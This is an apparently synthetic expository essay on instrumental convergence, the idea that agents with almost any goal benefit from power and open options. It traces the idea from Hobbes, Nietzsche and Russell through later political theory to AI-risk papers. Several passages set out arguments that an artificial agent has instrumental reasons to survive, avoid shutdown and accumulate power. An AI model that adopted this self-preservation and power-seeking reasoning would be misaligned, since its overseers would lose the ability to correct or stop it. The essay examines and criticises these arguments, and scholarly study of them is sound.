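# Power and open options as the common means to almost any goal

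## What it means to call power a means to every goal

Power, in the broadest sense, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, health, knowledge, allies and freedom of movement all contribute to it, and people with very different aims want these same things. Thomas Hobbes built this observation into his seventeenth-century definition of a person's power as the present means to some future good. Since then, political theorists, economists and, most recently, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have developed versions of the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it and to keep their options open. An agent is anything that chooses actions in order to reach goals, including people, organisations and some AI systems.

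The claim that power is a means to almost any goal is attractive because it would make prediction possible with very little information. If it holds, an observer can predict something about how a stranger, a foreign government or a new machine will behave without knowing their goals.

### Goals, options and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. For someone who loves the sea, being at the coast is a final goal and buying a train ticket is an instrumental one. The same thing can be either kind of goal. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that humans usually place some final value on staying alive, while an artificial agent need not. It would still have an instrumental reason to survive if its goal lay some way in the future, because by surviving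 it could help to achieve that goal.

Some instrumental goals serve so many final goals that agents with different final goals would share them, and these are called convergent instrumental goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to stopping for fuel, which almost all drivers have to do at some point, wherever they are going.

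An option is an outcome, or a set of chances of outcomes, that the agent could bring about from its current situation. To compare options that involve chance, decision theorists use expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to a good dinner, 0.6 to a cup of coffee and 0 to nothing. A coin toss between dinner and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent chooses the coffee over the toss.

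Assuming that an agent follows this procedure limits how it pursues its goals but not what those goals are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, stresses that an agent can maximise expected utility with any ranking of outcomes.

An observer may not know the ranking. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a very intelligent machine would do in that case. The observer might know what its designers set out to build and trust that they succeeded. Or the machine might be a copy of a human mind and inherit human motives. Failing both, the observer can look for reasons that would apply under almost any goal. Gallow takes this last approach in *Instrumental Divergence*, using an imaginary agent called Sia, who might want to calculate digits of pi or put a company logo on the face of the moon. Gallow treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires,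 with no outcome favoured in advance. The randomness describes only the observer's ignorance, since Sia knows what she wants.

### Power as what an agent could bring about

AI researchers define power in broadly similar ways. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and a person in physical restraints has little of it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) defines it roughly as whatever is useful to many different agents with many different aims in their environments. Tarsney defines it as influence over the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions.

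Under any of these definitions of power, an agent can avoid losing access to outcomes now within reach, or it can bring new ones within reach. People usually call the first keeping options open, and the second is closer to what they mean by gaining control.

Survival is the clearest case of avoiding a loss. A dead agent has only one option, which is whatever happens without it. A living agent could usually get much the same result by doing nothing, so, as Tarsney argues, staying alive keeps that option and many others. Money is an example of gain, since it raises the chance of success in most projects an agent might take up. Information is another. An agent that learns something for free can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so free information never removes an option, and it may add some by letting the agent fit its action to the facts. The same act can both avoid a loss and bring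 a gain. A person who saves part of a salary avoids losing choices that an illness might otherwise take away, and may later afford things that were once out of reach.

The definitions do not specify what the power is over, so three terms are useful. "Power to" is the ability to bring something about, whether or not it involves other people. "Power over people" is the ability to determine what other people do or what happens to them. "Power over nature" is control of things that have no goals of their own, such as a river or a stock of steel.

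### Two doors

A small example shows why anyone would expect agents with unknown goals to favour open options. An agent stands in a corridor with two doors and cannot come back once it goes through one. Behind the first door is a violin. Behind the second are a bicycle and a telescope, and the agent may take only one of them. The agent knows what lies behind each door and goes where its favourite prize is. An observer knows the layout but nothing about the agent's tastes. Which door should the observer expect it to choose?

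With three prizes and no ties, there are six possible rankings. If the observer has no reason to think one more likely than another, each has probability 1/6. The violin comes top in two of the six, and the bicycle or the telescope comes top in the other four, so the agent takes the second door with probability 2/3.

With n prizes behind the second door, there are n + 1 in all, each equally likely to be the favourite, so the agent takes the second door with probability n/(n + 1). That is 90% with nine prizes and 99% with ninety-nine. It never reaches 100%, because there is always some chance that the agent wants the violin.

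The agent wants one particular prize, not choice for its own sake, and that prize is more likely to be behind the second door. The example also shows the agent both preserving and increasing its power. Going through the second door preserves more, because it gives up only one reachable prize while the first door gives up two. If somebody adds a third prize behind the second door, the agent has more prizes within reach there, and the probability that the door leads to the one it wants rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

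The observer can also ask how well the agent will do behind each door. Suppose its utility for each prize is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A single prize is then worth 1/2 on average, the better of two is worth 2/3, and the best of n is worth n/(n + 1). These averages match the probabilities above because if the best prize behind the second door is worth, say, 0.7, the violin has a 70% chance of being worth less. Turner and colleagues' formal measure of power starts from averages of this kind.

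Gallow describes a version that takes place over a series of days. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and the agent can't return to one it has passed up, it will wait on the first day with probability 9/10, because nine of the ten possible favourites come later.

### What the doors leave out

Opening either door takes no money or effort, but getting or keeping a real option usually does, and even a free one takes effort to think about. Gallow notes that a person may reasonably prefer a short, curated list of options to a long one, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment.

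The example also involves no risk. Suppose the second door has a one-in-four chance of jamming and leaving the agent with nothing, which it values at 0, while the prizes have random values between 0 and 1 as before. The agent now takes the second door only if three quarters of the value of the better prize behind it exceeds the value of the violin. That happens with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so the risk cancels the advantage of the extra prize. Adding more prizes raises the probability, but never above 3/4.

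The corridor example also leaves out other people. An agent's options can depend on theirs, though this is not always so. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all happen to like the same toppings and are so deferential that any one of them could have changed the order by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it. Once they want different things and stop deferring, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others cannot prevent it. An agent that seeks power in that situation is, to some extent, also seeking to reduce the power of others. Whether this holds in a real case depends on the people and the resources at stake, which the two-door calculation does not include.

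The most serious omission is information about the agent's actual goals. If the observer learns that the agent is a violinist whose instrument has just been stolen, the 2/3 is worthless. Tarsney acknowledges this and does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Gallow grants random desires for the sake of argument, but thinks it is fair to worry that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary.

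When we don't know what an agent wants, the odds we assign also depend on how we list the prizes. If there are a hundred nearly identical grey pebbles behind the second door, the formula gives a 100/101 chance that the agent most wants a pebble rather than the violin, which hardly anyone would bet on. The formula assumes each pebble is as likely as the violin to be what the agent wants most, but most agents that care about objects at all would regard the pebbles as one prize.

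Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to the model of Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Shutdown is a single state there, and most goals favour the rooms. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most goals favour going in. Either most agents would go in, which would make the danger easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much alike. In the second case, we can infer little about whether the agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. This is a strong objection to merely counting states, but it is weaker where the extra options differ in ways that matter for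 many goals, as being alive differs from being dead.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued without limit

People who call power a means to every goal may be claiming that power is useful for most goals, that agents will pursue it, or that agents will pursue it without limit, however much this harms others. Thorstad carefully separates these three claims, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing them.

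Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines two claims. It says that some things would raise an agent's chances of success under a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects the inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the money is not worth the time it would take and the attempt would probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what the attempt would require and how likely it is to succeed, as well as on how useful the thing would be.

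The claim that power is useful is the easiest to establish, and some definitions make it too easy. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then more of it is always useful, but Gallow remarks that the same is true of cost-free birthday candles. Carlsmith's definition partly shares this problem, since anything that failed to help a wide variety of agents would not count as power. Defining power as the range of outcomes an agent can reach is more informative, because it leaves open whether a larger range helps.

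The two doors support a claim about pursuit when an agent of unknown tastes chooses freely between two alternatives. With more alternatives, the claim weakens. If the corridor has nine more doors, each with one new prize behind it, the agent is still twice as likely to choose the door with two prizes as any other door, but five times out of six it chooses a different one. Gallow makes the general point that an option can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely.

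The corridor example does not show that an agent would pursue power without limit. Thorstad notes that most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for the same money even if they could get away with it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. People have several goals at once, often including regard for others. Thorstad therefore asks for a separate argument that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument about catastrophe requires.

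In the example of the doors, an agent may even have a reason to stop adding prizes. When the best of n prizes is worth n/(n + 1) on average, a third prize adds 1/12 to that average and a tenth adds only 1/110. An agent that had to give up 0.01 in value for each prize, before finding out how much it liked any of them, would stop at nine. This reason depends on the agent's goal, though. An agent that wants one good prize will soon have enough, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible can use more steel, factories and energy as long as each extra paperclip is worth the resources needed to make it.

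## Power as the means to any future good, from Hobbes to Russell

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, as a decade of civil war in Britain was ending. He wanted to explain why people without a government would fight one another, and to persuade readers to obey the one they had. Part of his explanation is that people who disagree about what is good still need many of the same means to get it.

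### Riches, knowledge and honour as kinds of power

Hobbes first groups these means together in a discussion of intelligence in chapter 8, *Of the Virtues Commonly Called Intellectual, and Their Contrary Defects*. He writes that thoughts serve the desires as scouts and spies, finding the way to what a person wants, so people with weak desires think dully. The desires that most affect intelligence are those for power, riches, knowledge and honour. He reduces all four to the desire for power, because riches, knowledge and honour are "but several sorts of power".

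In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a person's power as their present means to obtain "some future apparent good". The word "apparent" matters because Hobbes recognises no greatest good at which everyone aims. For him, a good is whatever seems good to the person who wants it, so a miser and a missionary can both have power in the same sense.

Hobbes divides power into natural and instrumental. Natural power is an outstanding faculty of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental power comes from natural power or fortune and is a means of acquiring more power. It includes riches, reputation, friends and good luck. Hobbes compares the growth of power to fame, which increases as it spreads, and to a heavy body, which moves faster the further it travels.

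Much of what Hobbes lists works only through other people. Friends and servants are power because they add their strength to one's own. Riches are power for a generous owner, who can use them to win friends and servants, but a miser's fortune only attracts envy. A reputation for power is itself power, since people who need protection attach themselves to whoever has it. The sciences are only a small power, because few people know enough to recognise them. A good general is valued more in war than in peace, and an honest judge more in peace than in war. What counts as power therefore depends on what other people need and believe, which makes Hobbes's means to any good less universal than his definition suggests.

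The reduction in chapter 8 also shows only that knowledge can serve as power, and people may want knowledge for other reasons. Hobbes himself describes two motives for seeking it in chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*. Anxiety about the future makes people look into causes, because knowing them helps people arrange the present to their best advantage. Curiosity leads a person from an effect to its cause, then to the cause of that cause, until they reach God. Anxiety fits the reduction well, but curiosity looks like a desire for knowledge as a final goal, with any usefulness as a side benefit.

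### Why the pursuit does not end

Chapter 11 also contains Hobbes's best-known statement on the subject, that all mankind has a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He does not put this down simply to greed. Some people do hope for greater pleasures, but others would be content with moderate power and still cannot stop, because they cannot make sure of what they have without acquiring more. With the help of chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the argument runs as follows:

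1. People go on wanting things for as long as they live, so they care about being able to satisfy their future desires as well as their present ones.
2. Satisfying future desires takes means, which is to say power.
3. Other people want some of the same things and are able to take them. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others.
4. Where no authority stands over everyone, nobody can rely on the others to hold back.
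5. Whether someone's present means are enough therefore depends on what others might bring against them. The most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until no remaining power is a threat.
6. The others can reason in the same way, so what one person gains for safety makes the rest less safe, and they too need more.

Hobbes leaves the sixth step mostly implicit, but an example shows how it works. Suppose two farmers each employ ten guards, and neither wants the other's land. If a farmer's chance of keeping the farm in a dispute equals that farmer's share of all the guards, each has a 50% chance. If one hires five more, that farmer's chance rises to 60% and the neighbour's falls to 40%. The neighbour then hires five too, and both are back at 50% but paying more in wages.

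Hobbes's argument depends on an uncertain future, rivals, and the lack of a common authority. Uncertainty alone would not lead to an endless pursuit of power. A farmer with no neighbours who stores grain against bad harvests can stop once he has enough for the worst run he reasonably fears. Rivals would not lead to an endless pursuit either if each were certain that the others would never attack. And neighbouring farms protected by a court with reliable officers would have little need for guards. Hobbes thinks kings show what happens without such a court. They are the most powerful people of all, but they keep forts, garrisons and spies along their frontiers because they have no authority above them.

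A fourth, less obvious assumption is that getting more power makes a person safer. It may not. A neighbour who sees five new guards arrive might attack before there are ten. Hobbes's remark that a miser's riches invite robbery illustrates the same problem. Where visible gains provoke attack, people who want safety have a reason to stay modest or to hide what they have.

The paperclip maker has an unlimited goal, whereas Hobbes argues that even modest goals can lead people to seek power without limit. His argument applies more widely, since it covers people who want only a quiet life. It is also more fragile, because people lose this reason to seek more power if their rivals go away or a trustworthy authority arrives.

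### Is power absolute or comparative?

Step 5 treats power as something one person has relative to others. Hobbes had already defined it this way in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640). He begins with a list much like the later one: the faculties of body and mind, then riches, authority, friendship and good fortune. But because one person's power hinders the effects of another's, he concludes that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers cancel out when they oppose each other.

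That holds when people work against each other, but not for Tarsney's deferential friends, who all have complete power over the same pizza. Hobbes's general definition of power in *Leviathan* leaves out the formula about excess, but he still calls natural power an "eminence" of faculties, which suggests being better than others at something.

Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes Power in the State of Nature*, argues that the formula from the *Elements* accurately describes life without government in chapter 13, where one person's gain is another's loss. It does not describe the relation between an established ruler and the ruler's subjects, because the ruler's wealth and strength come from theirs.

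The philosopher Sandra Field sees a different change in Hobbes's idea of power. In *Relational Power* she argues that the early Hobbes located a person's power in their own faculties, while the later Hobbes made it depend on social life, so that nobody could identify it by looking at the individual alone. Steinberg, in *On Sandra Leonie Field*, summarises this as a move from power as an internal capacity to power as "concrete efficacy". Field's reading is compatible with the *Elements* being the more openly comparative book, because two people's strength can be compared even if each has a certain amount of it inside them, as two weightlifters do. Reputation, however, exists only in other people's opinions, and the later list gives far more weight to things of that kind.

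So Hobbes's power is a stock of means, some of them personal and some consisting of other people's attitudes, and it becomes comparative when its owners are in conflict. This makes a large difference to the claim that power helps with almost any goal. Everybody can gain more means, for instance through better farming, but most people who try to be stronger than everybody else will fail.

The *Elements* gives another reason why people never stop seeking power. Those who reach the top in one kind of power pursue another, as long as they think someone is ahead of them in anything. Hobbes's examples are the Roman emperors Nero, who took up music and poetry, and Commodus, who fought as a gladiator. Nero did not need music for protection, so this restlessness comes from a desire to be first and would continue even in perfect safety.

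### Does everyone seek ever more power, or only a few?

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes the restless desire for power to all mankind. In chapter 13, however, he distinguishes people who enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires from others who would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds". He says the second group must also expand their power, because people who only defend themselves will not last long.

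C. B. Macpherson, in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), took this distinction seriously and asked what sort of society could force moderate people into the contest. His answer was a competitive market society, where people can constantly encroach on each other without open violence. He thought Hobbes had attributed the habits of such a society to human nature. David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), emphasized self-preservation, which everyone cares about whatever their temperament. Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), divided people into "dominators", who want power over others for its own sake, and "moderates", who do not, and argued that moderates have reason to strike first when they can't tell which kind they are facing.

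On Kavka's reading, a few dominators are enough to make moderates prepare for the worst. Suppose one person in twenty is a dominator and can't be recognised by appearance. Someone with twenty neighbours then has a 64% chance of living near at least one, and someone with fifty has a 92% chance. A moderate who prepares in this way will look much like a dominator to everyone else.

It is less clear that Hobbes needs any dominators. *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals* reconstructs the problem of distrust and anticipatory violence without dividing people into dominators and moderates. The order of chapter 13 supports this reading. Hobbes first derives distrust from the fact that people of similar ability want things they cannot share, and says that anticipation is the reasonable response. He then uses the word "also" to introduce people who enjoy conquest, who worsen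 a danger that already exists.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh doubts that security explains most of the fighting in Hobbes. In *Hobbes on the Causes of War* (2011), he argues that war comes mainly from disagreement, which touchy people take as a sign of contempt. Hobbes names glory as a cause of quarrel, along with competition and distrust, and says it makes people fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". In *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* (2020), Abizadeh adds that Hobbes dropped from *Leviathan* his earlier argument that war comes primarily from vainglorious individuals pursuing domination.

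If Abizadeh is right, the insecurity argument explains less of why Hobbes expected war. The argument itself is no weaker, because Hobbes states it separately in chapter 11 and it doesn't depend on anyone taking offence. The two accounts also lead to different expectations about agents unlike us, since an agent with no pride would be immune to insult but could still lose its means to a rival.

### Why people would hand their power to a sovereign

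Hobbes thinks people seek power after power, yet he expects them to give it up. He argues in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, that power is worth having for the sake of preservation and a contented life, and that private power fails to secure them.

Hobbes rules out less drastic remedies. Promises are no protection when nothing enforces them. A small alliance is not enough, because a few extra fighters can give the other side victory. A large crowd in which everyone follows their own judgment wastes its strength because its members oppose one another. A crowd that unites under one leader for a single war will split up once the enemy has gone. He concludes that everyone must confer their power on one person or assembly, the sovereign, who can frighten people into keeping the peace and direct their joint strength against foreigners. He thinks this combined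 power is the greatest that humans can make.

Each person gives up the right of self-government on condition that the others do the same. The condition is essential. If the two farmers each dismiss their fifteen guards and split the wages of a constable strong enough to punish either of them, both can be safer and richer. But a farmer who dismisses the guards while the neighbour keeps fifteen has no chance of holding the farm. Giving up the right is a form of commitment, the deliberate removal of one's own future options, and it benefits each person because the others do it too.

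The transfer is good evidence that Hobbes thinks most people value power as a means. The same reasoning leads them to accumulate power while they are in danger and to surrender it when that serves them better. In Chapter 11, he says that people who love ease, fear death or want leisure for study will agree to this most readily.

People who enjoy power for itself are harder to win over. *War by Other Means* (2018) concentrates on those whom Hobbes describes as too stubborn to correct, like jagged stones that will not fit into a building. Threats of death may not deter people who love risking their lives, and several scholars have suggested that Hobbes meant to educate them instead. The article doubts this, because Hobbes thinks that passions steer thought and that thought has little power to change passions. On its reading, he redirects such people by teaching them that a stable state is a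 good place to win superiority, provided that they appear civil. Some of them go on exploiting their fellow citizens behind that appearance. This is a serious drawback, and it shows that a bargain designed for people who want safety does not automatically suit people who want to dominate.

The other difficulty is that subjects escape the danger from their neighbours by creating a sovereign who is more dangerous than any neighbour. Hobbes replies, in a passage Read quotes, that a monarch's riches, power and honour arise only from those of the subjects. This gives a ruler a reason to want a prosperous country, but much less reason to treat any particular subject well, or to tolerate subjects who are strong enough to resist. The agreement also does not by itself make the sovereign strong, because people can grant a ruler every right to command and then fail to obey. Field (2014) argues that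 Hobbes's concept of political power changed because he came to see that defending the sovereign's authorised power was not enough.

### Power wanted for its own sake

Hobbes thought people seek power largely so that they can live and live well. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche reversed this order of means and ends. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he proposed that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that life itself is will to power. He saw self-preservation as only one of the frequent results of this drive, and thought people would risk their lives to exercise power.

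Readers disagree over whether Nietzsche meant the will to power as a theory of all life or as a claim about human psychology. Either way, if an agent wants power for its own sake, we don't need to show that power is useful to explain why the agent seeks it, and removing the danger will not make the agent stop. But this claim is less general than the argument from usefulness, because it applies only to creatures that have the drive.

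Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and logician, wrote *Power* (1938) when dictators ruled much of Europe. He thought that power was as fundamental to social science as energy is to physics. He also thought that power, like energy, takes several forms, including wealth, weapons, civil authority and influence over opinion, and that one form can turn into another but none is the source of all the others.

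Russell defined power as the production of intended effects. Under this definition, a banker whose blunder ruins a town has shown no power, because the banker did not intend the ruin. Hobbes had defined power by the means a person holds, while Russell's wording points to what the person actually brings about. After 1950, political theorists disputed whether an unused ability counts as power.

He also saw that the definition allows only rough comparisons. If two people want similar things, and one achieves everything the other does and more, the first has more power. But if two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one succeeds only at painting and the other only at getting rich, Russell saw no way to decide which is more powerful. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat power as a single quantity, because agents will often be ahead in different things.

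Russell separated power over human beings from power over dead matter and non-human life. His book is mostly about the former, though he thought the growth of the latter, through science, was the chief cause of change in the modern world. Power over people can act on their bodies, as when a state imprisons someone, through rewards and punishments, as when an employer gives or withholds a job, or on opinion, through propaganda and the training of habits. Hobbes's list mixes all of these with strength and skill. Irrigating a field and commanding a labour force both produce intended effects, so separating the kinds of power makes it possible to ask which kind an agent needs for its goals.

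Russell considered love of power one of the strongest human motives. He thought that once people are moderately comfortable, they tend to pursue power rather than more wealth, or to pursue wealth for the power it brings. He also thought the motive was stronger in some people than in others. Love of ease, pleasure and approval all limit it, and in timid people it may take the form of following a leader and sharing in the leader's success. Hobbes similarly observed that people who love comfort are more willing to obey.

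Russell also distinguished people who want power as a means from people who want it as an end by how they choose their goals. The first group starts with some other desire and then looks for the power to satisfy it, while the second chooses goals by how likely they are to bring power. For example, one politician enters public life to get certain laws passed, and another adopts whatever programme seems most likely to win. The two may behave in exactly the same way while those laws are popular, so an observer can distinguish them only when the laws become a liability, by seeing who gives them up.

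## Political theory after 1950: power as ability, money and domination

Russell left it unclear whether an ability that nobody uses counts as power. In the 1950s American political scientists had a practical reason to settle this, because they disagreed about who ran the country. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had argued that a small elite held the positions from which the big decisions were made, and that holding them mattered more than using them. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl replied that nobody had examined a series of actual decisions to see whether this elite got its way (Lukes 2005, *Power*).

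### Power as a change in what someone does

Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) treats power as a relation between people. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A police officer who diverts drivers down a side street has power over them, but someone who stands on a street corner and commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would have kept right anyway.

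Dahl measures A's power over B as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p2 is the probability of the same response if A does nothing. In Dahl's example, a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so M is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

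This kind of power is a poor candidate for a universal means, because power over Jones's holiday reading is useful only to someone who wants Jones to read. Dahl also doubts that different powers can be added up. A professor can make ten students come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the police can get half the drivers parked illegally near the professor's office to move on. Dahl thinks the question of which has more power has no answer unless a researcher has some reason to treat the two as comparable.

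Dahl and two colleagues also ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. Walter George ranked high on both foreign policy and taxation, while Eugene Millikin and Harry Byrd ranked high on taxation and low on foreign policy. If political power were a single resource that its owner could use on any issue, the two rankings should largely agree. The differences are only weak evidence against that view, though, because senators specialise, and a low score may reflect lack of interest.

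The method had a flaw that Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank at the top, even though the Senate would have power over the senator. Getting what one wants is different from causing it. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority and each member is equally likely to vote either way. A motion passes with probability 3/4 if a given member supports it and 1/4 if that member opposes it, so M is 1/2. An outsider with no vote has an M of 0, even if they happen to share the majority's opinions and are pleased with every decision.

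The British political philosopher Brian Barry called getting what one wants without having to act luck, not power. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, ask whether we sometimes credit people with power when they have only benefited from good luck. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, resists Barry's sharp division between the two and argues that an agent's place in a social structure can give it power even where it does nothing. Whether we call such cases luck or power, they limit the argument that every agent has reason to seek power, because an agent has that reason only to the extent that it would not otherwise get what it wants.

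### Power as a currency and as joint action

Money can serve many purposes, and Lukes compares power to it to distinguish someone who can decide only one issue, and so lacks liquidity, from someone who can use their power on many. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons took the analogy much further in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963). A banknote is useful because people accept it in exchange for goods. Power, for Parsons, is a general capacity to get people to carry out binding obligations. They comply because they accept the obligations as legitimate, given the community's goals, and expect penalties if they refuse.

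Parsons used banking to argue that power is not zero-sum, meaning that one person can gain power without others losing an equal amount. If a bank takes in deposits of 100 and lends out 80, the depositors can still spend their 100 and the borrowers can spend 80, so the community has 180 to spend. Similarly, citizens who trust a government let it make commitments before they have approved each one, so it can do things that nobody could do before. The bank would fail if all its depositors wanted their money on the same day, and a government that has lost its citizens' trust is in a similar position.

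Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, found Parsons's account of power at least as partisan as the one Parsons wanted to replace, because it sets aside most of the conflict that other theories of power try to explain. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, attacked Parsons's analogy between power and money, arguing that power rests on command of force, exists before any law recognises it and, unlike money, places one person above another.

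The analogy with money also fails in the way that matters most if power is to be a universal means. A shopkeeper will take a customer's money for a hammer whatever the customer wants it for, but power in Parsons's sense can be used only for collective goals. A minister who sends the police to collect a private debt is therefore no longer using power in this sense, and a gangster's threats never count as power.

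The political philosopher Hannah Arendt went further and denied that power is a means. In *On Violence* (1970) she tied it to "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert". Power belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together, so a person "in power" merely acts in the name of others. She reserved the word "instrumental" for violence. Even slaveholders, who were outnumbered by their slaves, ruled more through their own organised solidarity than through superior weapons. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* mentions her one exception, a ruler with perfectly obedient "robot soldiers", who would not depend on supporters.

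Part of the disagreement is about words, since most writers would count the slaveholders' guns as power too. But Arendt also makes the factual claim that nobody can store up other people's support as they store grain or gold. If she is right, somebody who wants power for unknown future purposes must keep giving others reasons to cooperate. Lukes objects that she and Parsons define power in a way that hides conflict, though people study power mainly to learn how some people get others to comply. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, finds both theories insightful but flawed, and adds that the zero-sum view cannot explain how democratic politics mixes conflict with cooperation.

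### An ability, its use and its resources

Lukes had first published his book in 1974, as an attack on Dahl's method. He argued that people exercise power by winning open disputes, by keeping issues off the agenda and, most effectively, by shaping what others want so that no dispute arises. Calling power a means to whatever a person wants takes those wants as given. If Lukes is right, some people want what they do because of someone else's power, and a person may be content with few options because others have taught them to expect no more.

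In the first edition of *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes defined an exercise of power as affecting someone contrary to their interests. In the 2005 edition he called this a mistake. He argued that power is a capacity, which its owner may never need to use and may use to benefit others. Domination, which works against the interests of the people subject to it, is only one kind of power.

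This brought him close to the British political theorist Peter Morriss, whose *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) treats power as an ability to bring about outcomes. An ability is easy to confuse with its exercise or with the resources behind it, called its vehicle. Dahl's followers confused power with its exercise when they looked for it only in decisions that somebody had won. Lukes illustrates the difference between resources and power with the United States in Vietnam, where military superiority did not amount to power over the outcome.

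Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes the second point. He thinks equating power with resources is not a fallacy if resources are measured relative to what other people have. For example, a bidder with 100 pounds can buy a clock at auction if the only other bidder has 90 pounds, but not if the other has 110, so we need to know both sums to tell who can get it. Comparing resources works less well when the outcome also depends on skill or resolve, as it does in war.

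Morriss also separates a general ability from what he calls ableness, which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. A strong swimmer locked in a cellar has the ability to swim but not the ableness. An agent that cannot foresee its circumstances has reason to build up general abilities, but they help it only when its circumstances let it use them. Counting the outcomes someone can bring about does not measure power in either sense. Lukes points out that a judge who can impose the death penalty has more power than one with a wider choice of lesser sentences, and that such comparisons always depend on a judgment about what matters in people's lives.

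### Is power over people a special case of power to?

If power is the ability to bring about outcomes, and some outcomes are things other people do, then "power over" people is one kind of "power to". Lukes accepts this and finds the distinction between the two in the Latin of the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who used *potentia* for a thing's power to exist and act, and *potestas* for having someone in one's power.

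Pamela Pansardi, in *Power to and Power Over* (2012), questions whether "power to" and "power over" are really two concepts, stressing how much people who live together depend on each other. Someone who wants to build a house, publish a book or get to work needs others to do certain things. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, answers that this dependence is an important fact about human life but doesn't change the concept of power, which is still the concept of an ability. Robinson Crusoe can have the power to do things before he meets anyone.

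In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) argues against the opposite reduction, which treats all social power as power over others. He thinks it comes from confusing power over people with power to succeed despite their resistance. A burglar who picks a lock overcomes the owner's precautions without getting the owner to do anything, whereas a conductor directs eighty willing musicians without having to overcome resistance. On Abizadeh's account, an agent's social power is its capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this makes all of an agent's power social. If both groups can be empty, even the ability to move a stone alone would count as social power.

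Abizadeh's central point does not depend on that detail. Suppose a builder who can lift 50 kilograms has to raise an 80-kilogram beam. The builder can buy a winch, ask a friend, or order an employee to help. All three give the builder power to raise the beam, but only the last clearly involves power over a person. So an argument that everyone has reason to want power to do things does not by itself show that everyone has reason to want command over others. It shows this only when the other options are unavailable or cost more, or when the goal is to have someone obey.

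### Rawls's list of all-purpose goods

The American philosopher John Rawls gave political theory its best-known list of universal means in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, their talents or their aims in life. They are like an observer dealing with an agent of unknown goals, except that the goals are their own. To compare societies, they need something they can assume they want whatever their aims are.

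Rawls's answer was primary goods, "things that every rational man is presumed to want", because they are normally useful whatever a person's life plan. Society distributes some of these: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Others, such as health and intelligence, are natural goods that society influences but does not directly distribute. Rawls needed the list to compare people's shares, and he did not predict that everyone would try to accumulate these goods.

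Some people, such as a monk who has taken a vow of poverty, seem not to want more primary goods. Rawls replied that it is still rational to choose a larger share from behind the veil of ignorance, because nobody has to accept more than they wish. Free information is harmless for a similar reason, since people can ignore it.

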